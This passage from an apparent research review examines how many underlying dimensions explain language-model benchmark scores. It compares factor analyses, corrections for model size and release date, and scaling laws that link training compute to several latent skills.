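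The estimate is rough for two reasons. Some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, and with so few, even two unrelated benchmarks would typically show a rank correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative. The benchmarks also cover different periods. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

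### Studies that found more than one dimension

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported three factors in the first factor analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They used 29 models, most of them versions of GPT-3, InstructGPT and early models from Cohere and AI21. The 27 tasks came from HELM, a public collection of tests for many kinds of language task. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances how well a solution fits against its complexity, and then rotated the factors in a way that allows them to correlate.

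The three factors were labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension covers tasks such as summarising news and answering questions about a passage. Language modelling is the ability to predict the next piece of text, and reasoning covers mathematics problems and abstract patterns. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling for 31% and reasoning for 17%. The solution fitted the data rather poorly, as expected with only 29 models, but a Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, also produced three factors with similar loadings.

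A few unusual models shape these factors. In the published factor scores, the two largest InstructGPT models account for nearly four fifths of the variance in reasoning, and one small model, InstructGPT ada, accounts for over half of the variance in language modelling. The reasoning factor may therefore describe what set those two models apart in 2022 more than a lasting division between abilities.

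The study also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions, correlated at +0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling. If instruction tuning caused these differences, a single change in training can have an efficiency multiplier above 1 on some tests and below 1 on others. But both correlations depend heavily on the few models with the most extreme scores, because all of them had been instruction-tuned.

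Burnell and colleagues did not report a general factor, but their data contain one. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance. The correlations between the three factors suggest that a general factor above them would be practically the same as comprehension, although estimates from 29 models have wide margins of error. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning. Language modelling and reasoning correlate at 0.22 with each other, which is only as much as their correlations with comprehension would predict (0.43 × 0.51 = 0.22).

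Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) applied PCA to a much newer and more varied set of scores, including video, computer use and programming. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that carry most of the weight, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A second component was close to the threshold of parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise.

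The second component had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps (0.42 for The Agent Company, 0.37 for OSUniverse and 0.35 for OSWorld). Its negative weights were on two tests that use video or images (−0.35 and −0.28) and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI, so it could equally be described as a contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI. Burnham sees it as a little evidence that developers have to work on each ability separately, because Anthropic had focused on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

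Maimon and colleagues found the largest number of factors, eight, across 44 tasks. Their paper appeared in 2025, and a journal version followed in July 2026.

| Factor | Tasks that load strongly on it |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | Recognising paraphrases (0.86 and 0.85), sentiment of film reviews (0.83) |
| Entailment and bias | Deciding whether a text supports a statement (0.92 and 0.89), social bias (0.73) |
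| Long-document comprehension | Questions in a conversation about a text (0.88), summarising news (0.86) |
| Truthful instruction following | TruthfulQA |
| Domain knowledge | Yes/no questions on a passage (0.84), medical exam questions (0.80) |
| Social and ethical judgment | Detecting toxic comments (0.38), MMLU (0.33) |
| Precision and fidelity | Faithful summaries (0.78), MATH (0.49) |
| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA (0.68), synthetic reasoning problems (0.42), trivia (0.42) |

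Some of these factors are much better supported than others. Eight tasks load at 0.79 or higher on long-document comprehension, while no task loads above 0.38 on social and ethical judgment. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on truthful instruction following, which accounts for about 45% of the variance in that factor's scores across the sample of 60 models.

Maimon and colleagues tested their eight-factor solution by leaving out a random 30% of the models in each of five runs. All eight factors reappeared with only small changes. They also varied the number of factors. With six or seven, some of the skills merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight stayed roughly in place and the extra ones were redundant. These checks suggest that the pattern is stable for this set of tasks and models, but they do not show that each factor is a separate ability,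 because a stable difference in answer format or difficulty would pass the same checks.

Format and difficulty seem to affect which factor a task loads on. Tasks with a fixed set of answers mostly load on the factors for general language understanding, entailment and social judgment, while tasks in which the model writes its own answer mostly load on long-document comprehension, truthful instruction following and precision. Easy tasks, on which most models do well, tend to load on the first factor, general language understanding, even if their subjects differ. For example, paraphrases of news sentences and the interpretation of legal contracts both load on it. One would expect this if some of the eight factors reflected the S-curve instead of separate skills.

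The largest recent table of benchmark scores supports a much smaller number of factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, filling 23.3% of the table. They hid some of the scores and tried to recover them with different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the smallest error and also explained over 90% of the variance in the largest sub-tables with no gaps.

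Zeng and Papailiopoulos's final method, which works with log-odds, predicts a hidden score with a median error of 4.6 points. Changing the software that runs a test can shift the score by more than 5 points, so some of the error may come from differences in testing. A third skill would need a large effect on scores to stand out from that error. Before the analysis, they kept only one version of each model and each benchmark. Otherwise, near-copies could have made the scores look more predictable than the underlying abilities are.

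### Why the counts run from one to eight

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | How the number was chosen | Dimensions | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić (2023, history) | 1,232 | 22 | Several rules and judgement | 1 | 85% |
| Burnell and colleagues (2023, history) | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024, history) | 591 | 12 | Fit of a bifactor model | 1 general, 1 smaller | 65.6% for the general factor |
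| Burnham (2025) | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Parallel analysis | 1, and a borderline second | About 50% for the first |
| Maimon and colleagues (2025) | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 | At least 85% together |
| Haznitrama and colleagues (2026) | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) | 84 | 133 | Prediction of hidden scores | 2 | Over 90% together, on complete sub-tables |

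The number of benchmarks does not explain the pattern, since 44 tasks gave eight factors and 133 benchmarks gave two. The rule for keeping factors explains more of it. Kaiser's rule keeps a factor only if it explains more than 10% of the variance in a table with ten benchmarks, but more than 2.3% is enough in a table with 44. If the factors must together explain 85% of the variance, the first factor is enough in Ilić's data, but the factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found explains 75%, so at least one more would be needed.

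A factor can pass a statistical test without being easy to interpret. Maimon and colleagues repeated their analysis on MTEB, a leaderboard for models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and classification. They kept six factors. The sixth explained more variance than a factor from random data would, but most tasks loaded on it only weakly and shared no clear theme.

The choice of rotation also matters, because it can remove the general factor from the results. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which spreads the variance that all tasks share across the eight factors. Their eight factors are therefore compatible with a strong general factor. Ilić avoided varimax because such rotations mathematically rule out a general factor.

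The general factor's share of the variance depends more on the breadth of the tests than on their number. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that the first component explained 95% of the variance for ten models on 23 tasks, and parallel analysis retained no other component. All 23 tasks belong to one field, and with only ten models a smaller dimension would be hard to detect. In Burnham's tests of video, mathematics and office work, the first component explained only about half of the variance.

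An unusual test can fall outside the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three kinds of test that neuropsychologists use with people. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, in which the model has to find the missing picture in a grid, correlated at only 0.09. Ten models provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that a set of tests with several visual puzzles could produce a factor that the ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis cannot.

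Dividing a benchmark more finely can make its scores look more or less multidimensional. Sha and Zhao found that MMLU-Pro has an effective dimensionality of 1.1 when each of its 14 subjects is a column, and 6.8 when each question is. Averaging by subject removes most of the noise in single answers, along with any differences between questions on the same subject. On BFCL, the test of calling software functions, the finer division had the opposite effect. The second component explained 26% of the variance with one column per category but only 5% with one per question, because a small, unusual category no longer counted as much as a large one.

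Correlations between benchmarks depend on how widely the tested models range in ability. Suppose that general ability and a benchmark-specific part each contribute a variance of 1 to every score. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 1/2 = 0.5, and with ten benchmarks the first component explains 55% of the variance. If the analyst adds much weaker and much stronger models to the same benchmarks, so that general ability has a variance of 4 while the specific part stays at 1, the correlation rises to 4/5 = 0.8 and the first component explains 82%. Ilić's models differ enormously in size, so it is unsurprising that the first component explains a high share of the variance.

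Model size correlated with the largest factor in each of the early studies. Its correlation with the general factor was 0.48 in Ilić's data and 0.54 in the later study by Ilić and Gignac, where its correlation with the smaller factor for knowledge and reading was only 0.11. Burnell and colleagues used the logarithm of size and found correlations of 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling.

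Finally, researchers have to decide how to handle missing scores. Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This average leaves out anything peculiar to the model itself. If a model is unusually poor at vision for its general level, its filled-in vision score will hide this, which makes the scores look more one-dimensional than they are.

Filling in missing scores can also create an artificial dimension. If only a handful of models, most of them from one developer, have results on two agentic benchmarks, the missing scores on both are filled in from the same few models. The two sets of scores then rise and fall together even for models that nobody tested. A borderline component with its largest weights on agentic benchmarks therefore needs confirmation from complete data. The complete sub-tables that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used avoid this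 problem, but they favour popular benchmarks, which may be more alike than benchmarks in general.

### Whether reasoning, coding and knowledge recur

Several studies have a factor called reasoning, and two have one for comprehension. One can check whether the names refer to the same thing by comparing how the same tests load in different studies. The studies by Burnell and colleagues and by Maimon and colleagues share enough tests for this comparison.

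| Test | Burnell and colleagues | Maimon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| XSum (summarising news) | Comprehension, 0.91 | Long-document comprehension, 0.86 |
| CNN/DailyMail (summarising news) | Comprehension, 0.85 | Long-document comprehension, 0.81 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | Comprehension, 0.60 | Long-document comprehension, 0.80 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Comprehension, 0.88 | General language understanding, 0.79 |
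| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | Comprehension, 0.72 | Domain knowledge, 0.84 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Reasoning, 0.96 | Domain knowledge, 0.46; precision, 0.39 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Reasoning, 0.86 | Precision, 0.49 |
| BBQ (social bias) | Reasoning, 1.01 | Entailment and bias, 0.73 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Reasoning, 0.64; comprehension, 0.45 | Entailment and bias, 0.64 |

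(A loading can exceed 1 when the factors correlate.)

Reading long texts is the most consistent skill in the table. The two summarising tests and QuAC fall under the same factor in both studies, even though the studies used different models and rotations. The other comprehension tests split up, as one might expect with eight factors instead of three.

Reasoning is much less consistent across the studies. The tests that define it for Burnell and colleagues are spread over three or more of the eight factors, and none of the four in the table has its main loading on graduate-level reasoning. Two other tests, one with synthetic reasoning problems and one about legal arguments, load on both reasoning factors, but only at 0.42 and 0.40 in the later study. Surprisingly, BBQ and TruthfulQA, which measure bias and misconceptions, have the two highest loadings on the earlier reasoning factor, and a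 trivia test loads on the later one.

A third analysis, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), covers 19 models and five benchmarks. Its second component splits the mathematics tests, contrasting GSM8K and a coding test with MATH and GPQA. This split could reflect difficulty, since GSM8K is much easier than MATH.

Two studies can find the same dimensions but describe them along different axes, so a strict comparison would first rotate one set of loadings towards the other. The studies would also need to share many tests and use similar models. Until someone does this, the table is better evidence that the factors' names are unreliable than that the dimensions differ.

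These studies have had little chance of finding a coding factor. The tasks used by Burnell and colleagues and by Maimon and colleagues include no programming tests, and neither do the two studies based mainly on MMLU. Burnham's data include several, of which SWE-bench Verified and Aider polyglot have weights of 0.23 and 0.29 on the first component. The second component separates models by their performance on agentic tasks, which is related to coding but not the same. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that SWE-bench Verified correlates strongly with mathematics tests, so a coding factor, if there is one, probably overlaps heavily with mathematics. Testing for one would require a table of scores with several coding benchmarks and few gaps.

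Knowledge appears more often, but usually together with reading. The smaller factor of Ilić and Gignac combines the two. In the earlier three-factor study, WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, loads at 0.82 on the comprehension factor. Maimon and colleagues have a separate factor for domain knowledge, but it includes BoolQ, which supplies a passage containing the answer with each question. One explanation is that most knowledge tests also test reading. Another is that both abilities improve with more and better training text, in which case they would stay correlated even on tests that measured each one separately.

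The names of factors also depend on who chooses them. Burnell and colleagues relied on task labels assigned by the first author, a cognitive scientist. Maimon and colleagues asked language models to propose names and then edited them. Burnham first described the second component as a division between agentic and visual tasks, until a colleague recognised it as a difference between Claude and another company's models. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, but a division between tasks might last, while a difference between two companies could disappear with their next models.

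An efficiency multiplier for "reasoning" is hard to interpret without the factor loadings. Under the three-factor solution from 2023, a new training recipe could raise the reasoning score by producing a model that better avoids social bias and common misconceptions, whereas under the eight-factor solution the model would have to do better on GPQA.

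## Why one factor dominates

Four things could explain the large general factor in benchmark scores. Language models may have one underlying ability that most tasks draw on. The score tables may mix old, weak models with new, strong ones, which would make almost any two benchmarks correlate. Developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time. Or researchers may have picked benchmarks that are too alike.

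More than one of these explanations can be true. Which ones are true matters for measuring efficiency, because developers who improve separate abilities in parallel can produce equally high correlations between benchmark scores even if each ability has its own efficiency multiplier.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that developers must improve separately, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

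Factor analysis cannot distinguish a shared ability from a shared budget as the cause of correlated scores. Suppose that mathematics and coding are unrelated skills, but a larger budget lets a developer improve both. Differences in budget contribute a variance of 3 to each skill, and work on that skill alone contributes a variance of 1. The two skills then correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, the same correlation as between mathematics and coding in the four-benchmark example. If the variance of 3 came from a shared ability instead, the correlations, eigenvalues and loadings would all be identical.

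Extra training in coding alone would also improve mathematics in the deep world, but not in the contingent one. The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text from the web, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

Burnham suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, might be stronger evidence for the contingent world than the "Claudiness" component, because developers would need less of this data if every skill improved together. But they could be buying it even if training on it also improves performance on other tasks.

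A more direct test would be to check whether an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data correlates with the general factor. But outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot easily say what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make exceptions to the general factor look more common than they are.

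### Model size

Larger models tend to score higher on most tests, so differences in size could produce a general factor without any other common cause. Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 subtasks of BBH that range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. For each subtask, he fitted an S-curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. He then subtracted the predicted score from the actual score to get a residual, which is positive if the model does better than expected for its size.

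The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64 for the scores and 0.48 for the residuals. By the formula in the previous section, the first component's minimum share of the variance falls from 66% to 51%. Size therefore explains part of the general factor but leaves a large part unexplained.

Parameter count explained only 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. Some of the rest could still be an effect of scale, because parameter count ignores the amount of training text, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in training compute.

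Shared base models are another possible cause. Many models on the leaderboard are further-trained versions of the same base models, and a good base model can raise the scores of every model built on it. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as a common influence on every skill, and further training as an intervention on those skills.

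Kearns then built size into the factor analysis itself. In his structured capabilities model, each latent skill depends on size:

skill = w × log(parameters) + residual.

Each benchmark score, converted to log-odds, is a weighted sum of these skills plus an error specific to that benchmark. The weight w is the rate at which a skill grows with model size, and the residual accounts for differences between models of the same size.

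Kearns concludes that the general factor in ordinary factor analysis is a proxy for size. His main evidence is that the largest factor explains 72% of the shared variance in a standard analysis and only 41% in the structured model. But the two analyses differ in two ways, since the structured model also uses log-odds. A third version, with log-odds but without size, separates the two changes:

| Version | Size included | Shares of the shared variance |
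|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | No | 72%, 16% |
| Log-odds | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log-odds | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Switching to log-odds accounts for nearly all of the fall, and adding model size changes almost nothing. Size improved the Akaike information criterion, so it helps explain the scores, but it did not split the general factor. Shares of 41% and 36% are still compatible with a general factor, because the skills can correlate. The three largest skills all increase with model size, with an R² (the fraction of variance explained) between 0.38 and 0.55.

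These three skills start to rise at successively larger model sizes. The first covers simple tasks such as counting, the second covers tasks such as sarcasm and logical deduction, and the third covers tasks in which a model must track several changes. Separate abilities could plausibly appear in this order, but the tasks also get harder in the same order, and differences in difficulty alone can produce extra factors.

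Kearns also tested how well the skills predict new benchmarks. He withheld one subtask at a time and estimated the skills from the other 18. He fitted the relationship between the skills and the withheld subtask on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a method that uses five principal components as the skills, and 3.56 for model size alone.

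The structured model's advantage over principal components is only weak evidence in its favor. The structured model did better on just 12 of the 19 subtasks, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one subtask, Temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the averages. The principal components also came from raw scores instead of log-odds. Both methods did better than size alone by a much wider margin. Scores on other tasks therefore contain a good deal of information that size does not, so the general factor is more than a measure of size.

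### Release date

Developers rarely publish the parameter counts of their strongest models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release dates instead. The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and cover 421 configurations on twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), and τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench (software tool use). The main results are based on the 96 configurations that have scores on all twelve benchmarks.

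The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis retains only that one. An S-curve fitted to release date explains about half of the variation in models' scores on the leading factor (R² = 0.505).

To see how much of the general factor is a shared trend, Zhu applied a date adjustment. For each benchmark j, this fits a straight line

standardised score = a_j + b_j × release date + residual,

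and repeats the factor analysis on the residuals, after rescaling them to a variance of 1. Before the rescaling, the adjustment lowers the covariance between benchmarks j and k by b_j × b_k × (variance of release date). If the general factor were nothing but a shared trend, it would disappear. If it had no connection with release date, nothing would change.

The result lies between these extremes. In an analysis with three factors, the first factor's share of the shared variance falls from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points is just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu set before the analysis, so Zhu reports the test as failed. The 95% interval for the drop, from −5.3 to +32.7 points, is too wide for the exact figure to matter.

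A 15-point fall in the first component's share of variance can also mean that release date explains half of the general factor. In the four-benchmark example, the first component has a variance of 3.0 and the others add up to 1.0, so its share is 75%. Suppose release date explains half of the first component's variance and none of the others'. After adjusting for date, the first component has a variance of 1.5 out of a total of 2.5, or 60%. The share falls by only 15 points because the total variance shrinks too.

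The share also depends on other choices. Before date adjustment, it is 90.2% with one row per model, 91.8% with log-odds and 94.5% with ranks. As Zhu notes, the data only weakly determine the leading factor's direction. The first principal component's 79.4% does not depend on how many factors the analyst extracts, so it is safer to quote.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer made a similar adjustment for release date, using the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% of the variance (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond). All ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive after the adjustment.

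| Analysis | What the adjustment removes | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Parameter count | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of shared variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

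A sizeable general factor survives in all three analyses, but this does not prove that there is one underlying ability. Models released in the same month still differ in size, budget and reasoning setting, and each of these can raise or lower many scores together. On the 58 configurations with known training compute, Zhu found that adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu attributes this difference to overlap between the two variables, since later models are also larger. With so few configurations and such an unstable measure, the difference may equally be noise.

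### Structural and predictive tests

Zhu also ran two tests of whether the four benchmarks of paid work measure something that the other eight do not, and the tests gave different answers. The structural test looked for a separate factor behind the four. The predictive test checked whether several factors forecast their scores better than a single index does.

Parallel analysis kept only one factor after date adjustment, so the work benchmarks failed the structural test. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four work benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor. The second factor covered academic knowledge and instruction following. The third consisted largely of CritPt, a set of physics research problems on which most models score close to zero, so this factor may reflect difficulty more than a separate skill. The factors also correlated with each other at up to 0.72.

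In the predictive test, Zhu withheld one work benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in new scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037 of the benchmark's variance, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. Two, four and five factors also predicted better than the average. The reduction was slightly larger for the eight academic and technical benchmarks, at 0.048, so the extra structure is not specific to paid work.

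These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. With two decision-tree methods, three factors did worse than the average, raising the squared error by 0.18 and 0.23. Decision trees sort models into groups by cut-off values and predict a typical score for each group. With only 96 configurations, each additional input gives them more chances to split on noise, and they were less accurate than ridge regression even with a single index. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against extra dimensions, but it shows that their benefit is small enough to depend on the method.

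The structural and predictive tests can disagree because their thresholds are very different. On Zhu's unadjusted scores, a second component needs an eigenvalue of 1.57, or 13% of the total variance, to pass parallel analysis. Its actual eigenvalue is 0.91, or just under 8%. But the first component leaves only about 21% of the variance unexplained, and the second accounts for over a third of that, so it can noticeably improve predictions while remaining far below the structural threshold. In the four-benchmark example, parallel analysis of components also misses the second skill, even though including it improves held-out predictions.

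Some of the predictive gain could come from giving reliable benchmarks more weight, which the factors allow and a plain average does not. This would help even if there were only one ability. The data also included benchmarks closely related to the one being predicted. For example, the analysis could use Terminal-Bench Hard to predict Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu did not run the stricter test of withholding all four work benchmarks at once.

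The predictive result is the more relevant of the two for efficiency multipliers. A dimension that explains 8% of the differences between models has little effect on a leaderboard ranking, but small differences in score can correspond to large multipliers. A dimension that parallel analysis rejects could therefore still account for much of the dispersion in multipliers.

### The range of models

The general factor is stronger when models differ widely in ability, and Zhu's data show how much they can differ within a short time. A cluster analysis split 409 configurations into an older group of 302, with a median release date of September 2025, and a newer group of 107, with a median of March 2026. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, the older group averaged 13.7 and the newer group 37.1.

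Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measured how leaving out the weaker models affects the effective dimensionality, or participation ratio. The table gives this value for all models and for the half with the highest average scores.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | All models | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 1.88 (458 models) | 2.86 (229 models) |
| Versions 1 and 2 combined | 12 | 2.11 (295 models) | 4.80 (148 models) |
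| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 (37 models) | 4.74 (19 models) |

Selecting the strong models is enough to produce an increase of this size, so the increase doesn't show that they are more specialised than weak ones. If scores in the four-benchmark example are normally distributed, dropping the half of the models with the lowest averages removes 64% of the first component's variance and leaves the other components unchanged. The first eigenvalue falls from 3.0 to 1.1, and the participation ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.7. The same calculation for Wang's twelve benchmarks, assuming the remaining variance is spread evenly, predicts a rise from 2.11 to about 4.5, slightly below the observed 4.80.

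The selection effect matters in practice because people usually choose between strong models. In 500 trials, Wang randomly divided the twelve benchmarks into two sets of six and compared the resulting model rankings. The two sets ranked different models first in 92% of the trials. Among the top half of models, the second component separated reasoning tests such as MATH and BBH from knowledge tests such as MMLU. A single score hides this difference, even if it separates weak models from strong ones very well.

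Krakauer looked at the range in another way, by dividing models into periods. On four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval), the first component's share rose and then fell:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

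Krakauer connects the fall to reasoning models such as o1, which improved more on some tasks than on others. This is plausible, but the samples are far too small to establish it. With only four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance by chance. By late 2024, leading models were approaching full marks on several of these tests, which also weakens correlations. When Krakauer added models in order of release and kept the older ones, the first component's share never fell below 90% and ended at 93%.

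He also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, and the average was −0.24, which he interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. However, removing this component makes a negative average almost inevitable. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on it, so each model's residuals must add up to about zero. If the residuals have similar variances, their correlations then average about −1/4, whatever the benchmarks measure.

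The individual correlations are more informative than their average. MATH and GPQA remained positively correlated at 0.59, as did GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 0.13 among those from the next six months. Each figure is based on at most eight models, so it is unclear whether the structure changed or the estimates are noisy.

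### The choice of benchmarks

The ADeLe Team, researchers who prefer to define abilities in advance, object to using factor analysis on language models at all. They argue that the method needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that AI research has neither. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human cognition, and human abilities keep much the same structure over time. Language models change every few months, and studies of them mostly use whatever benchmarks are available.

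Factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ. Every current model can write grammatical sentences, so grammar will not appear as a factor, although much of what models do depends on it. An ability that every model lacks will not appear either. A better training recipe could greatly improve such an ability, but the factors from earlier models would not reflect the improvement.

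Including many similar benchmarks also makes smaller dimensions harder to detect. Suppose an analyst adds four more mathematics benchmarks to the four-benchmark example, with the same correlations as before. The first component stays at 75% of the variance, but the second falls from 15% to 10%, because only two of the eight benchmarks now test coding.

The general factor also appears in much more varied data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 131 of their 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the first component when they used only reported scores. In Zhu's data, benchmarks of paid work correlated with academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other. Similar questions cannot explain why scores on banking tasks and graduate-level science rise and fall together.

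This reply addresses whether a general factor exists better than it addresses how large the factor is. Wang also analysed scores for 49 leading models on 31 benchmarks that included coding, writing, images and agentic tasks. The effective dimensionality was 7.12, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.33, compared with an average of 0.79 across Zhu's twelve benchmarks. The two analyses also used different models, so the choice of benchmarks is not the only possible reason for the difference. But a finding that one factor explains 80% of the variance partly reflects which tests were included.

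Finding one to three factors is compatible with the "jagged" abilities of language models, which can be excellent at one task and poor at another, although the ADeLe Team also see a contradiction here. If all models are good at trivia and bad at visual puzzles, this shows up in the average score on each benchmark, and standardising the scores removes those averages before the analysis. A single factor means that models differ from one another along one dimension, but each model can still be better at some tasks than others.

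### Date adjustment and algorithmic progress

Adjusting scores for release date is useful for comparing models that came out at about the same time. It is much less suitable for studying efficiency, because newer models have better algorithms and training data. The adjustment removes the part of the scores that release date predicts, and Zhu points out that this part contains real progress.

Date adjustment fits a separate slope to each benchmark and then discards the slopes. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 points a year on MATH. Some of this difference arises because models were already near the top of the S-curve on MMLU. But if new training recipes across the industry improved mathematics more than knowledge, that effect would also be in the slopes, and date adjustment would remove it. The remaining factors describe how models differ from others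 released around the same time.

The raw scores keep the slopes, but developers improved their recipes and used more compute each year, so the slopes reflect both. A steep slope on MATH could mean that newer recipes improved mathematical performance in particular, or that mathematical performance improves strongly with compute. Only the first would give MATH a higher efficiency multiplier. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know how much each benchmark score rises with compute when the recipe stays the same.

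## Scaling laws that connect training compute to several skills

Scaling laws predict a language model's performance from the resources used to train it. Several research groups have combined them with factor analysis in two-step statistical models, in which training compute produces a few latent skills, which in turn produce benchmark scores. Because these statistical models compare language models of different sizes within one family, they can separate the effect of compute from the effect of the training recipe.

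### From compute to skills to scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this approach in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores for 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande (common sense), XWinograd (the same kind of question in several languages) and ARC (school science).

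The first principal component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second, which they call reasoning, emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Training compute varies almost 50,000-fold between these models, which would make the first component large in any case.

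These components serve as the skills S₁, S₂ and S₃. For a model with training compute C, each skill is a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

S₁ = v₁ + u₁ × log C,

and likewise for S₂ and S₃. The levels v and the slopes u are specific to the family. A second equation turns the skills into the log-odds of a model's score on a task:

log-odds of score = a + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃.

The constant a and the weights w are specific to the task and the same for every family. A recipe can therefore affect scores only by changing how much of each skill a given amount of compute produces. (For the eight original benchmarks, the method uses a weighted sum of the skills without the log-odds.)

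The first equation fits well. Within each model family, the first component follows a straight line with an R² above 0.9, and the other two are generally linear too.

To test the second equation, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models that used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The three skills gave much better predictions than training compute did, including on tasks where performance had seemed to jump with scale. Predictions that they registered in May 2024 were also accurate for models released over the following months. However, the method estimates a new model's skills from its own benchmark scores, so its success shows that a few skills can predict performance on many tasks, but not that compute can predict the skills of a new model family.

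The weights vary between tasks. HumanEval had a large weight on two collections of agentic tasks, so a recipe that improves programming should help more on these tasks than its effect on general capability suggests.

### Equivalent compute differs between tasks

Ruan and colleagues express a model's performance as the training compute that a reference family, Llama 2, would need to match it. They call this quantity equivalent FLOPs. Dividing a model's equivalent FLOPs by its actual training compute gives its efficiency multiplier relative to Llama 2.

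The formula follows from the two equations. Let v and u now be the levels and slopes of the reference family. With compute C*, a reference model has the log-odds

a + w₁(v₁ + u₁ log C*) + w₂(v₂ + u₂ log C*) + w₃(v₃ + u₃ log C*).

Setting this equal to a + w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃, the log-odds of the model under study, and solving for log C* gives

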